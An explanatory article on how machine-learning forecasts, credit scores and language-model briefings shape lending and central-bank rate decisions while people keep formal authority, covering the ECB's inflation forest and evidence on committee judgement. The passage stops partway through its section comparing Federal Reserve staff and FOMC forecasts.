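# Human oversight and the upstream influence of machine-learning models in financial and monetary decisions

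## What does it mean for a model to sit upstream of a decision?

Banks and central banks use statistical models to prepare many of their decisions. A lender estimates how likely an applicant is to default. A central bank forecasts inflation before it sets the interest rate that influences borrowing costs across the economy. Some of these models now use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past data instead of following a formula written by an economist. The model's output usually goes to an officer or a committee, who may reject it and make the decision in their own name.

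An *upstream model* is one whose output people use to prepare a decision that a person or committee formally takes. The output may be a forecast, a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a draft text, and it is an *advisory output* as long as the decider is free to reject it. A decision that departs from the model's recommendation is an *override*. *Judgement* is the part of a forecast or decision that people add to what the models produce. *Influence* is how much the decision would have differed if the output had been different or absent. Influence is hard to observe because it depends on a comparison with something that did not happen.

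### Two decisions, from data to signature

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a decision made with an algorithm's help as a chain that runs from data to algorithm, recommendation, human and decision. In their lending example, the algorithm uses an applicant's credit history, income and demographic information to produce a credit score. The loan manager then accepts or rejects the application and sets the interest rate if the loan is accepted. For a larger loan, an analyst may first write a memo that includes the score, which a committee discusses before someone signs. The score can affect each of these steps. For example, an analyst who has seen a poor score may look harder for weaknesses in the accounts and so include more of them in the memo the committee reads.

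On 24 April 2026, Russia's central bank cut its key rate from 15.00% to 14.50%. According to its published summary of the discussion (Bank of Russia, 2026), the monetary policy and research departments presented their analysis of the economy before the decision and suggested a baseline forecast for 2026–2028, with some variations. Regional branches reported on local conditions, partly from business surveys. After reviewing the departments' estimates, the participants agreed that a rise in value-added tax had added about one percentage point to annual price growth. They disagreed about underlying inflation, which excludes one-off effects such as the tax rise. Most put it between 4% and 5%, but some put it at 5% or higher, and those who wanted to hold the rate relied on the higher figure. When the governor, Elvira Nabiullina, explained the cut that day, she relied on the bank's own forecast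 that tight policy would bring underlying inflation down to 4% in the second half of the year (*Statement by Bank of Russia Governor Elvira Nabiullina*, 2026).

The Bank of Russia does not name a machine-learning model in this summary, and the estimates may well have come from conventional methods. The summary still shows where a model would enter the process. Participants received the tax estimate as a number to accept, and the contested figure for underlying inflation depended on it. If the staff had overestimated the tax effect, underlying inflation would have looked lower and the case for a cut stronger, without any participant having argued for that. The European Central Bank, for example, gets such a number from a machine-learning model of inflation.

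### Formal and real authority

Economists had terms for this situation long before credit departments used machine learning. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, and the board has it over the executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

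Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects to propose. Each chooses how much effort to put into learning what the projects are worth. The principal learns this with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent has proposed. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal, because a blind choice would probably be worse. The agent therefore has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose a board signs every decision but informs itself in only 30% of cases, while its adviser is informed in 90%. The adviser then has real authority over 63% of the decisions.

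A *rubber stamp* is an approval given without independent examination, so that the output settles the outcome. In this model it is a sensible response by someone who knows less than her adviser. How often it happens depends on how much the principal investigates, and she investigates up to the point where

(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*).

Here *B* is the value of her preferred project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's preferred project, and *g*′(*E*) is the burden of a little more investigation. The left-hand side shrinks when the agent becomes better informed or when his aims move closer to hers, so she checks a good adviser less than a poor one. Overload has a similar effect because it makes investigation more burdensome, and Aghion and Tirole show separately that urgent decisions get only a cursory look. A loan officer with forty files to clear by evening faces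 both overload and urgency.

A credit model only partly fits the role of Aghion and Tirole's agent. Their agent has private interests, such as his career or a quieter life, and a model has none. Its output can still diverge from the bank's interests, because someone has to turn those interests into a target for the program. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, count this among the difficulties of giving decisions to AI. For example, a model trained to predict missed payments in the first year covers only part of what a bank wants to know about a ten-year loan. Aghion and Tirole's central result still applies, though, because it depends on who has the information.

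### Beliefs, defaults and effort

A model influences a decision most directly by changing what the decision-maker believes. For example, a loan officer who would have put an applicant's risk of default at 4% might see a score that implies 12% and revise her estimate to 9%. This is the intended effect, since the bank bought the model so that officers would learn from it.

An output can also change a decision without changing beliefs, by making people reluctant to depart from what it recommends. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyze this effect for a choice between a safe and a risky action. Their examples are judges and doctors, but the analysis also fits lending, where refusing is safe and lending is risky. Suppose the loss from refusing a good borrower is 1 and the loss from lending to a defaulter is 9. An officer who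 weighs only these losses lends whenever she puts the risk of default at or below 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now suppose that if she lends against a recommendation to refuse and the borrower defaults, she suffers a further personal loss of 10 because an auditor will ask why. Her threshold drops to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. If she puts the risk at 7% after reading everything, including the score, she will follow the recommendation and refuse an applicant she believes the bank should accept. McLaughlin and Spiess give two sources for the extra loss: fear of audits and backlash, and loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain, where people measure the loss relative to the recommendation.

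Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *Who decides?*, stresses that judges' decisions changed when recommendations were added even though the risk predictions stayed the same. New information therefore cannot fully explain the change. Albright's interpretation is that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes, which is the mechanism McLaughlin and Spiess describe, but here it favors leniency.

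Setting the agenda, like setting the default, shapes a choice before anyone weighs it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that propose options and frame trade-offs. Such a system can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same point about control over which hypotheses and evidence research teams see. Neither work measures the effect. In a central bank, the baseline forecast and its variations play this role. A committee can reject all of them, but it will spend most of its meeting comparing the scenarios it is given and can easily miss one that no one drafted.

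The remaining route is the decider's effort, which a model can affect before the decider has seen any output. Athey and her co-authors adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to a human agent working beside an AI, and find that the human puts in less effort as the AI improves, even when the human keeps the right to decide. In a simple version of their model, the human's effort equals 1 − *Eβ*, where *E* here is the probability that the AI finds the answer and *β* is how well the AI's choice suits the human. With *β* at 0.8, effort falls from 0.60 to 0.28 as *E* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A mediocre model can even leave the organisation worse off than no model. If the human's preferred choice is worth 0.8 of the best one to the organisation, adding an AI that succeeds half the time cuts the expected payoff from 0.80 to 0.68, because the AI doesn't fully make up for the human's reduced effort. These results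 describe an idealised worker, and how much a real credit officer's effort would fall is an empirical question.

People may decide differently when they expect their decisions to be compared with a machine's. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied tennis officials before and after players gained the right to challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. The officials made their calls without seeing the system's assessment, but they knew it could publicly overturn them. For balls landing within 20 mm of the line, mistaken "in" calls became more common by 8.6 percentage points and mistaken "out" calls less common by 4.1 points. There was no sign that officials took less care, as the overall error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 points lower, though this difference was not statistically significant.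 Officials probably shifted towards "in" calls because a wrong "out" call is more awkward to have exposed, since it stops play and reversing it forces the umpire into a further ruling that the players can dispute.

A loan officer faces a similar imbalance, although lending is very different from tennis and the tournaments did not adopt the system at random. If she lends despite a poor score and the borrower defaults, anyone can pull the file and compare the score with the outcome, but no file can show that an applicant she rejected would have repaid. An officer who expects this comparison has a reason to refuse borderline applicants even before she sees the model's output.

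### Why agreement rates do not measure influence

A bank that wants to show that its officers think for themselves often starts with the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the model's recommendation. Suppose a model recommends refusing 300 applicants, and officers who see the recommendation refuse 285 of them, so the agreement rate is 95%. Suppose also that officers judging the same files without the recommendation would have refused 240. The recommendation then changed at least 45 decisions, or 15% of the total. If the officers would have refused all 15 of the accepted applicants without seeing the recommendation, it changed 75.

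None of this is visible in the 95%. The same figure is compatible with very different amounts of influence:

| Refusals with the output | Agreement | Refusals when judging blind | Decisions the output changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 of 300 | 95% | 285 | 0 to 30 |
| 285 of 300 | 95% | 240 | 45 to 75 |
| 285 of 300 | 95% | 150 | 135 to 165 |

The rows differ only in the blind column, which shows what officers would decide without seeing the score. A bank that shows every officer every score has no data for that column. To get it, the bank has to withhold the score in some cases or have officers write down a view before they see it. Albright could measure how recommendations influenced bail decisions because some cases came without a recommendation.

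Even with the blind figure, the bank does not know whether the agreement was well founded. One officer may have approved the refusals without opening the files and made her 15 exceptions for applicants who telephoned to complain. Another may have read every file and changed her mind because the score reflected missed payments she had overlooked. Both agree with the model 95% of the time. The 45 changed decisions could be 45 avoided losses or 45 customers wrongly turned away, and repayment data cannot settle which, because the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Almog and his co-authors describe the same gap in research on bail, where no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have come back to court.

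Agreement can also make a model seem more influential than it is. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts how often a superior overrules a subordinate must correct for self-censorship, since subordinates hold back proposals they expect to fail. Training a model on officers' past decisions can produce the same pattern. The officers will then nearly always agree with the model, though it may change very little about what they decide.

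Frequent disagreement with a model does not prove that a person is deciding independently of it. Xu and Dean describe a loan manager who underweights high probabilities of repayment, so that when he reads a true estimate of 0.80 he acts as if it were 0.67. An algorithm that has learned this habit can report 0.94 instead, and the manager will then act on 0.80. He has departed from the reported figure but acted on the one the algorithm's designer intended. The example assumes that the manager has no information of his own and does not suspect that the report has been adjusted. Xu and Dean show that if he does realize this and responds strategically, the algorithm can convey only a rough range.

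### The official position that only people decide

Central bankers describe the role of AI mainly in terms of who makes the decision. After the April 2026 rate cut, Nabiullina told reporters that her bank uses AI as an assistant in routine operations and in the primary analysis of data, according to TASS's *Bank of Russia uses AI technologies for analysis*. She said the bank does not use it in monetary policy discussions or decisions, and that only people make the decisions. Cecilia Skingsley, then head of the Innovation Hub at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use for joint work, said something similar in June 2024. "We like to hold humans accountable," she said in The Star's *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says* (2024), and Fast Company quotes her as saying she could not see a future in which an AI sets interest rates. Her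 colleague Hyun Song Shin, the BIS's head of research, gave as a reason that setting rates involves judgement (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

These statements probably describe formal authority accurately. Nabiullina's goes further than most, because she rules AI out of the discussion as well as the vote. But primary data analysis comes before the discussion, and its results can reach the meeting in a departmental estimate, as the tax figure did, whatever tools the staff used. In the remarks TASS reports, she does not say how much the departments' estimates depend on AI.

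The BIS report that Skingsley presented urged central banks to use AI to sharpen their inflation forecasts, and she told reporters that this "will lead to better decision-making". A forecast can improve decisions only by changing some of them. If she is right, then, the people who set rates will sometimes vote differently because of a model. Her statement leaves open how often this would happen, how the model would affect their votes, and whether they would notice if it were wrong.

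It also leaves open what holding humans accountable requires. *Human oversight* means arrangements that let people with competence, information and authority question, change or reject a model's output. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or escalate it. Without those powers, approval risks becoming a formality, especially under *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. The approver may then take the blame for an outcome she had no real means of controlling. Lenders have already faced a legal form of this problem. In the European Union's SCHUFA case, the judges had to rule on whether a credit score that a bank relies on is itself the decision.

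## How does a model's output reach the committee table?

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, has published a fairly full account of one machine-learning model, a *quantile regression forest*, that it uses to forecast inflation. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) write in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* that the model has been part of the bank's preparation for monetary policy since the end of 2022. They say it helps staff produce their short-term inflation forecast and assess the risks around the baseline, the path staff consider most likely.

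Both products matter to the Governing Council, which sets the rates. Four times a year, staff of the Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks) publish projections that feed into the Council's assessment of the economy. A model used in both ways can affect the central figure in those projections and the warning that comes with it.

The model's output is a *density forecast*, which gives probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of one number. This is useful to a committee because a forecast of 2% inflation with equal risks on either side may call for a different interest rate from a forecast of 2% with a sizeable chance of 3%.

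### From sixty indicators to a range

Roughly speaking, the model finds past months that resembled the present one and bases its forecast on what inflation did after them. Most of the work is in deciding which months count as similar. To do this, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, in *Density forecasts of inflation*, chose 60 monthly indicators of inflation expectations, costs, economic activity and financial conditions, and added two recent readings of inflation itself. Their data start in December 1991. They match each month's indicators with inflation over the following three, six, nine or twelve months, and fit the model separately for each horizon.

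The model is built from regression trees. For each tree, the program finds the indicator and cut-off that best separate months followed by high inflation from months followed by low inflation. For example, it might split the months by whether a survey measure of consumers' price expectations was above 40. It then splits each group again, perhaps by unemployment or wages, and stops when further splits bring no improvement or would leave a group with fewer than ten observations. The final groups are the tree's leaves.

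A single tree fits its own data too closely and forecasts badly, so Lenza and his co-authors grow 500 different trees. The program trains each tree on months drawn at random, putting each month back after drawing it, so some months appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. At each split, the program chooses from a random third of the variables, which stops a few strong indicators from shaping every tree. Because the trees differ, their errors partly cancel out when the program combines them.

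To make a forecast, the program passes the current month's indicators down each tree until they arrive at a leaf. An ordinary random forest would average the inflation rates in that leaf. The quantile version keeps all of them, so that it can report percentiles. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a leaf holds ten past months, and that core inflation (which leaves out energy and food) ran at these annual rates over the six months that followed each of them:

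1.6%, 1.8%, 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.2%, 2.2%, 2.4%, 2.6%, 2.9%, 3.4%

The average is 2.3% and the median is 2.2%. The 16th percentile is the smallest value with at least 16% of the observations at or below it. Here that is the second-lowest value, 1.8%. By the same rule, the 84th percentile is the ninth-lowest, 2.9%. This leaf gives a central range of 1.8% to 2.9%, with a small chance of an outcome below or above it.

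The forest pools 500 such leaves, following a method that the statistician Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2006. A past month gets more weight the more often it shares a leaf with the current month. With only two trees and ten months in each leaf, a month in both leaves would get a weight of 10% and a month in just one would get 5%. The program calculates the final percentiles from these weighted months.

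Every value in the list has already occurred, so a range read from the leaves cannot extend beyond the highest inflation rate in the training data. A forest trained on data up to 2020 could not have given any probability to the record rates of 2022. Regular retraining helps only once the new rates have entered the data. Lenza and his co-authors retrained their forest every quarter in their tests, but both it and the linear model they compared it with still had difficulty forecasting the surge.

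### From a range to a warning

Staff turn the range into a risk signal by comparing it with their own projection. Suppose they project 1.9% in the example above. That is near the bottom of the range, and inflation was higher in seven of the ten comparable months, so the model signals an upside risk. A projection of 1.7% would be below the range, and inflation was higher than that in nine of the ten months. A projection of 2.2% would produce no signal.

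Arce and colleagues compare these signals with core inflation in 2025. For each quarter, they plot several model runs from around the dates of Governing Council meetings. Those for the first quarter date from 17 October 2024, 29 November 2024 and 28 January 2025. In the second and fourth quarters, the model's range lay mostly or entirely above the projection, and inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. In the quarters when the projection was closer to the middle of the range, it was closer to the outcome. The ranges narrowed as data arrived but still generally contained the final figure.

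The evidence is encouraging, but it covers one year, and the people who presented it work on the model and chose which runs to show. If each miss were equally likely to be in either direction, a model would get two warnings right by chance one time in four. In both quarters, the miss was also about the usual size. Lenza and colleagues found that the typical error in the staff's core projections three months ahead was 0.22 points between 2002 and 2022.

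The comparison also gives the model some advantage in timing. The staff's projection for the first quarter used information available around the end of November, while the last run of the model came two months later. Some of the gap between them may come from newer data that the staff would also have used in an updated projection. Arce and his co-authors refer readers to the journal version of the working paper for a real-time comparison from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2024.

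Using one model for both the forecast and the risk assessment creates a further difficulty. Suppose the staff would have projected 1.9% on their own and the model's median is 2.2%. If they move their projection halfway towards the model, to 2.05%, the warning becomes weaker although the model's output has not changed. If they adopt 2.2%, the warning disappears. The Council then receives a baseline and a risk assessment that agree, and a member could easily mistake this for confirmation from two sources when both are based on the same model. Arce and his co-authors do not report how much weight the staff give the model when they set the baseline, so an outsider cannot tell how often this happens.

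### How accurate the model is

Lenza and his co-authors tested the forest on about twenty years of past data. They trained it on data up to the end of 2001 and made forecasts, then moved forward one quarter at a time and repeated the exercise until December 2022. The table compares the forest's median forecast with the staff projections and with a simple rule that inflation at each horizon will equal inflation today. The figures are root mean squared errors in percentage points, which measure the typical miss and give extra weight to large ones. Headline inflation covers all consumer prices.

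| Months ahead | Headline: forest | Headline: staff | Headline: no change | Core: forest | Core: staff | Core: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.87 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

At six months the forest is about as accurate as the staff, which is impressive for a program that uses only its indicators. At longer horizons it is less accurate than the staff, and at twelve months it does worse than the no-change rule for both measures of inflation. The test also slightly favors the forest, which used revised data while the staff had only the figures available at the time.

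Interest rates affect prices with a long delay, and the ECB aims at price stability over the medium term. The forest model forecasts best over the near term, when today's decision can have little effect on prices. Its forecast can still influence that decision because the longer projection starts from it, but for the later part of the projection the Council has to rely on other models and on the staff's judgement.

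Lenza and his co-authors also scored the whole density forecast, using a measure that rewards a narrow range only if it lies close to the outcome. Lower scores are better. Six months ahead, the forest scored 0.23 for core inflation and 0.50 for headline inflation, while a combination of 500 linear models scored 0.24 and 0.49. At twelve months, the forest was again slightly better on core (0.37 against 0.39) and worse on headline (0.93 against 0.88). In the fourth quarter, it predicted the current year's headline inflation much better than a survey of professional forecasters (0.08 against 0.21), but the forecasters were better a year ahead.

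Another test measured calibration, meaning whether events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. The forest's headline inflation forecasts passed, but its core forecasts were less well calibrated. The 2025 record concerns core inflation, so the percentiles behind those warnings deserve some caution.

Accuracy also depended on the period. The linear models did better on headline inflation during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and its aftermath, and the forest did better in the years of low inflation before the pandemic. A good record in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how the forest would perform after the next large shock. Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2023) recommend the forest as a complement to the existing models, not a substitute, in *Forecasting euro area inflation with machine learning models*, a plain-language account of the work.

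In the same tests, the forest's median follows the published projections closely, even though the staff work mostly with linear models, in which a given rise in wages always has the same effect on inflation. The forest can let that effect change with circumstances. Lenza and colleagues found that the forest's and the staff's departures from the linear benchmark had a correlation of about 0.4 at three and six months and 0.3 at longer horizons. They suggest that the staff's judgement adds a mild non-linearity that the staff's models lack.

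The correlation is weak evidence for this explanation, though it may be right. Both departures are measured from the same linear forecast, so an unusually high or low linear forecast moves both in the same direction. Three forecasts that scattered independently and equally widely around a common path would produce a correlation of 0.5 between the departures. The forest and the staff are similarly accurate up to six months ahead, which is better evidence that they have something in common.

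Whatever the explanation, the staff were not copying the model, because the comparison ends in December 2022, just as the model was entering policy work. Like the blind column in the lending table above, it shows what the staff projected without the model's output. They have had access to that output since then, so close agreement could now mean that they reached the same view independently or that they followed the model.

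### The charts policymakers use

Philip Lane, who sits on the ECB's Executive Board and Governing Council, includes the output in his public charts. *Outlook for the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026), background slides for a dinner talk in London on 13 May, plots the forest's median for headline and core inflation, with shaded bands for the 16th to 84th and the 5th to 95th percentiles. The same chart shows the staff's March projections, a consensus of private forecasters and market prices for near-term inflation. According to a note underneath, the model had 39% of April's data when it ran. Another slide shows the forest's medians for goods and services inflation next to survey measures of companies' costs.

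The slides have the page header "2026-04-29+30 – GovC", which looks like a reference to the Governing Council's April meeting. The model run behind the goods and services charts dates from 22 April, a week before that meeting. However, several other series on the slides continue to 12 May, so the Council cannot have seen the slides in this form at the April meeting. The header does not establish that the Council saw the forest's estimates then, or that they affected its decision.

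Lane had also used the model in earlier talks. Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2025), in *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking*, reproduce charts from his speeches of October 2024 and March 2025. In the October chart, as in the later slides, the forest appears as one labelled line among several. This is a useful safeguard because anyone looking at the chart can see when the lines disagree. Agreement may be less reassuring than it looks, though, because the forecasters behind the lines follow many of the same statistics.

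Besides a forecast, the March 2025 chart divides the recent movement in inflation into contributions from wages, inflation expectations, producer prices and economic activity. The method, *Shapley values*, calculates how much the forecast changes when the program adds an indicator, averaged over all the combinations of other indicators it could join. Suppose the forecast is 2.0% with neither wages nor expectations, 2.4% with wages alone, 2.6% with expectations alone, and 2.8% with both. Wages add 0.4 points if they come first and 0.2 if they come second, so their contribution is the average, 0.3. Expectations contribute 0.5, and the two contributions add up to the full 0.8-point change.

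Lenza and colleagues warn that the contributions in a chart like this do not capture economic causes, though they are easy to read that way. In their own results, commodity prices contributed little to the forest's forecasts in 2019–2022, even though energy costs soared towards the end of that period. The researchers suggest that other indicators, such as inflation expectations, already contained this information. Someone who read the bars as causes might conclude that energy hardly mattered. That could lead to a different decision, because a central bank can ignore a temporary jump in energy prices more safely than a lasting rise in expectations.

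### What happens to expert judgement

In a footnote, Arce and colleagues remark that models of this kind may reduce the need for expert judgement, especially where it makes up for the limitations of traditional models. Staff may adjust a forecast because they think the linear models misread the economy, for example by missing that companies pass on large cost increases faster than small ones. A forest can learn this pattern from past data and may account for it as well as staff can.

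Staff also adjust forecasts to account for information that the indicators do not yet contain. Lenza and his co-authors give value-added tax increases, fiscal plans and the invasion of Ukraine as examples. A forest can respond to a tax increase only once the increase affects the data, by which time the committee may have met twice. The tax effect at the centre of the Bank of Russia's April discussion was an adjustment of this kind, and a model trained on past patterns would probably not have helped much with it.

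Even where the forest can replace judgement, the bank may lose a check on it. An economist who works out for herself that companies are about to raise prices reaches her view by a different route from the model, so agreement between the two is some evidence that the view is right. If she stops doing this because the forest already does it, the bank saves her time but has one fewer way of noticing when the forest is wrong. Athey and her colleagues find that people put in less effort as an AI improves, which suggests this could happen without anyone deciding on it.

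The ECB still seeks independent views. Arce and his co-authors mention a separate survey in which staff give their own quantitative assessment of the risks, but do not specify whether staff answer before or after they see the model's range. The survey's value as a check depends partly on that timing and partly on whether judgement improves forecasts at all, a question for the next section.

### Other central banks

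Surveys give very different impressions of how widely central banks use AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), the SEACEN Centre, a research and training body for central banks in Asia and the Pacific, approached 33 institutions and received answers from 19. Of these, 17 report using AI tools. Nine report using them in their monetary policy departments, and nine for forecasting inflation. OMFIF, a think tank that follows central banks and public investors, reports in *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) that 61% of central banks say AI does not yet meaningfully support their operations.

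The two results can be reconciled because the surveys measured different things. The SEACEN Centre counted pilots and small departmental applications, and its definition of AI included older rule-based systems. Eighteen institutions selected a use in economic analysis and forecasting, although only 17 said they were using AI. OMFIF asked public investors about meaningful support, in a survey that is more about managing reserves than setting interest rates. A bank could truthfully report a forecasting model in the SEACEN survey and no meaningful support in OMFIF's.

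According to OMFIF, central banks keep AI away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences. finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* quotes one participant as saying, "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people." Nabiullina took much the same position.

*Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader survey by a statistics committee of central banks, which collected answers from 60 jurisdictions between September and November 2024. Of the respondents, 88% already used generative AI, mostly to produce text and code, but few applications had gone beyond the pilot stage. Respondents expected AI to affect cyber security, statistics and research more than core policy. AI could still have considerable upstream influence on policy, because policy committees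 get much of their evidence from statistics and research.

More recent figures suggest growing use among economists. Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*, which draws on answers from 31 central banks, found that most economics departments now use machine learning alongside traditional models, which they still prefer for forecasting. The *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, a summary of the same research, shows that respondents rated AI's effect on their work at an average of three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. None of these surveys measures how often a model changed a decision.

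Some tools are used further upstream than the ECB's forest. BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) describes a random forest that picks out social media messages about prices, which researchers then turn into a daily measure of inflation expectations. It also describes a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units, that divides services inflation into parts due to inertia, expectations, the state of the economy and external prices. An economist could use either result in a forecast, and a committee member reading that forecast might not know that machine learning was involved.

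The choices of the people who build such tools can matter as much as the data. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, uses neural networks to estimate trend inflation in the United States. The ECB has not said that it uses this research in policy. He trains the same model in two versions, one to estimate the persistent part of inflation today and the other to estimate the level that best predicts inflation over the next year. During the recent surge, the forward-looking trend peaked eight to twelve months before the current one. For most of a year, a committee could have heard that underlying inflation was rising or that it was falling, depending on which version the staff showed it. Before a committee meets, such a choice could already have changed an estimate like the one that divided the Bank of Russia's April meeting.

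In *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking*, Chapman, Desai and colleagues (2026) describe the Bank of Canada's move from experimenting with these tools to using them regularly. Much of the published work they list is fairly conventional and uses machine learning only for forecasting, statistics and text analysis. They also warn that complex and opaque models create a risk of overreliance on automated decision-making.

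### When a language model writes the briefing

Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own, reach the committee differently. In *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, Araujo, Bruno and colleagues describe central banks using these models to follow the news, process survey answers, and classify and summarise documents. One institution in the SEACEN Centre's survey reported benefits from using AI to summarise research, meeting minutes and work plans. Another had approved Microsoft's Copilot assistant for research, data analysis and drafting in every department.

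When a model summarizes evidence for a committee, it determines which evidence the committee sees. The committee can set aside a forecast it distrusts, but it cannot correct for an omission it does not know about. Suppose a central bank collects reports from 40 companies, of which 34 expect to keep their prices stable and six, all suppliers, plan large increases. A language model writes that most companies expect stable prices. This is true, so a staff member who checks it will let it stand. But the six suppliers' plans may be the most important information in the reports, because Lenza and colleagues found that inflation accelerates once the share of people expecting higher prices passes a certain threshold.

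Many banks try to make language models more reliable with *retrieval-augmented generation*. The bank assembles a collection of documents it trusts. When someone asks a question, a search program finds passages that appear relevant, and the language model writes an answer from them. Araujo and colleagues say the method reduces false statements and makes answers easier to trace to their sources. But relevant material can be lost at each step. The bank may leave a document out of the collection, the search may miss a passage that uses different words, and the model may drop a passage that the search found. Links to the sources help a reader check the statements in the answer, but to find a missing passage she would have to read the documents herself, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

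The same problem can arise in lending. Suppose a company applies for a loan of €5 million, and a language model drafts a two-page credit memo from the file. According to the memo, sales have grown by 12%, debts are manageable and the company has always paid on time. The memo leaves out a note to the accounts showing that one customer provides 45% of sales under a contract that ends next spring. The credit officer compares every sentence with the file and finds no mistakes. The committee then spends its meeting on the interest rate and the collateral, and nobody asks about the contract.

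A human analyst could leave out the same note, but the committee can ask her what else she saw in the file, and she may remember the contract once someone mentions customers. Ten analysts will also probably overlook different things, while a bank that drafts all its memos with one model and one set of instructions could repeat the same omission across the whole loan book. Better instructions can reduce this risk, for example by requiring every memo to name the largest customers. Such instructions work for dangers the bank has already thought of, and they give whoever writes them considerable influence over what the committee discusses.

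Mistakes in a summary are also harder to discover later. The ECB can compare its forest's forecasts with actual inflation within a few months, but there is no published figure to check a briefing against. Chapman and colleagues note that the data used to train AI tools keep changing, which makes past results hard to reproduce. A bank that has not kept the original briefing may be unable to recreate it. Formal rules may offer little help, since American guidance on bank models excludes generative AI, as a later section explains.

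It is much less clear how much such texts change their readers' judgements than how well the forest performs. The closest evidence from a central bank is research at the Bank of Italy, described by Araujo and colleagues, which found that the value of AI-generated summaries depended on the reader. People with more education, and those more familiar with the bank's *Economic Bulletin*, tended to prefer summaries written by humans. Committee members are probably more like these readers than like the general public, so they may be more critical of a machine's draft. But a reader can dislike a summary's style and still base her view of the economy on it. The research also concerned readers of a bulletin, not a committee making a decision, so it does not estimate the effect on an interest rate or a loan.

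A bank could measure that effect by taking a set of real files and having a language model draft the briefings for a random half and staff draft the rest. Each member would then give a forecast or a credit decision before the discussion begins. If the two groups of files are otherwise alike, a systematic difference in the answers shows how much the drafting matters. A second reading of the full files would help show whether the difference came from something the drafts left out. A rate-setting committee has too few members and meetings to get a precise answer this way, but a lender that prepares several hundred memos a month could learn a good deal within a year.

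## Can a committee correct a forecast that all its members have read?

The best evidence on whether a committee's judgement improves an expert forecast comes from the United States, where both the advisers and the committee record their forecasts. The staff of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors prepare a forecast about a week before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates. Since 1979, the committee's members have also made forecasts, which go to Congress twice a year. The staff's forecasts stay confidential for five years, after which anyone can compare both sets with what happened.

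Most of this record predates machine learning, and none of the studies below compares a committee with a machine-learning forecast. The Federal Reserve does not explain how its staff make their forecasts, but outsiders believe they combine economic models with judgement, according to Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*. The record therefore shows what a committee adds to forecasts that staff economists have probably already corrected. A committee might add more to a model's uncorrected output. The European Central Bank's forest is an intermediate case. Its output reaches the Governing Council partly through staff projections, and it resembled those projections even before the staff used it.

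### The staff against the committee

Christina and David Romer published the best-known comparison in 2008. They used forecasts of inflation, unemployment and economic growth from 1979 to 2001. The FOMC published its members' forecasts only as a range, so the Romers took the midpoint, usually after the three highest and three lowest forecasts had dropped out. They then estimated which combination of the two forecasts came closest to the outcome:

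outcome = *a* + *b* × staff forecast + *c* × FOMC forecast + error

The weight *c* measures how much of the committee's adjustment to the staff forecast is reflected, on average, in the outcome. Suppose the staff forecast inflation of 3.0% and the committee forecasts 3.4%. If *c* is 0.5, inflation will on average be 0.2 points higher than when the committee agrees with a staff forecast of 3.0%. If *c* is zero, the committee's adjustments are unrelated to the staff's errors.

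For inflation and unemployment, the Romers found that *b* was close to one and *c* close to zero. When Filippou and colleagues repeated the calculation for the same years, the staff's inflation forecast had a weight of 1.06. The FOMC's growth forecasts did contain some useful information, but they were too similar to the staff's for the data to separate the two reliably. The staff also made smaller errors on average, even though the committee's members had seen the staff's forecast and could have matched its accuracy by copying it.

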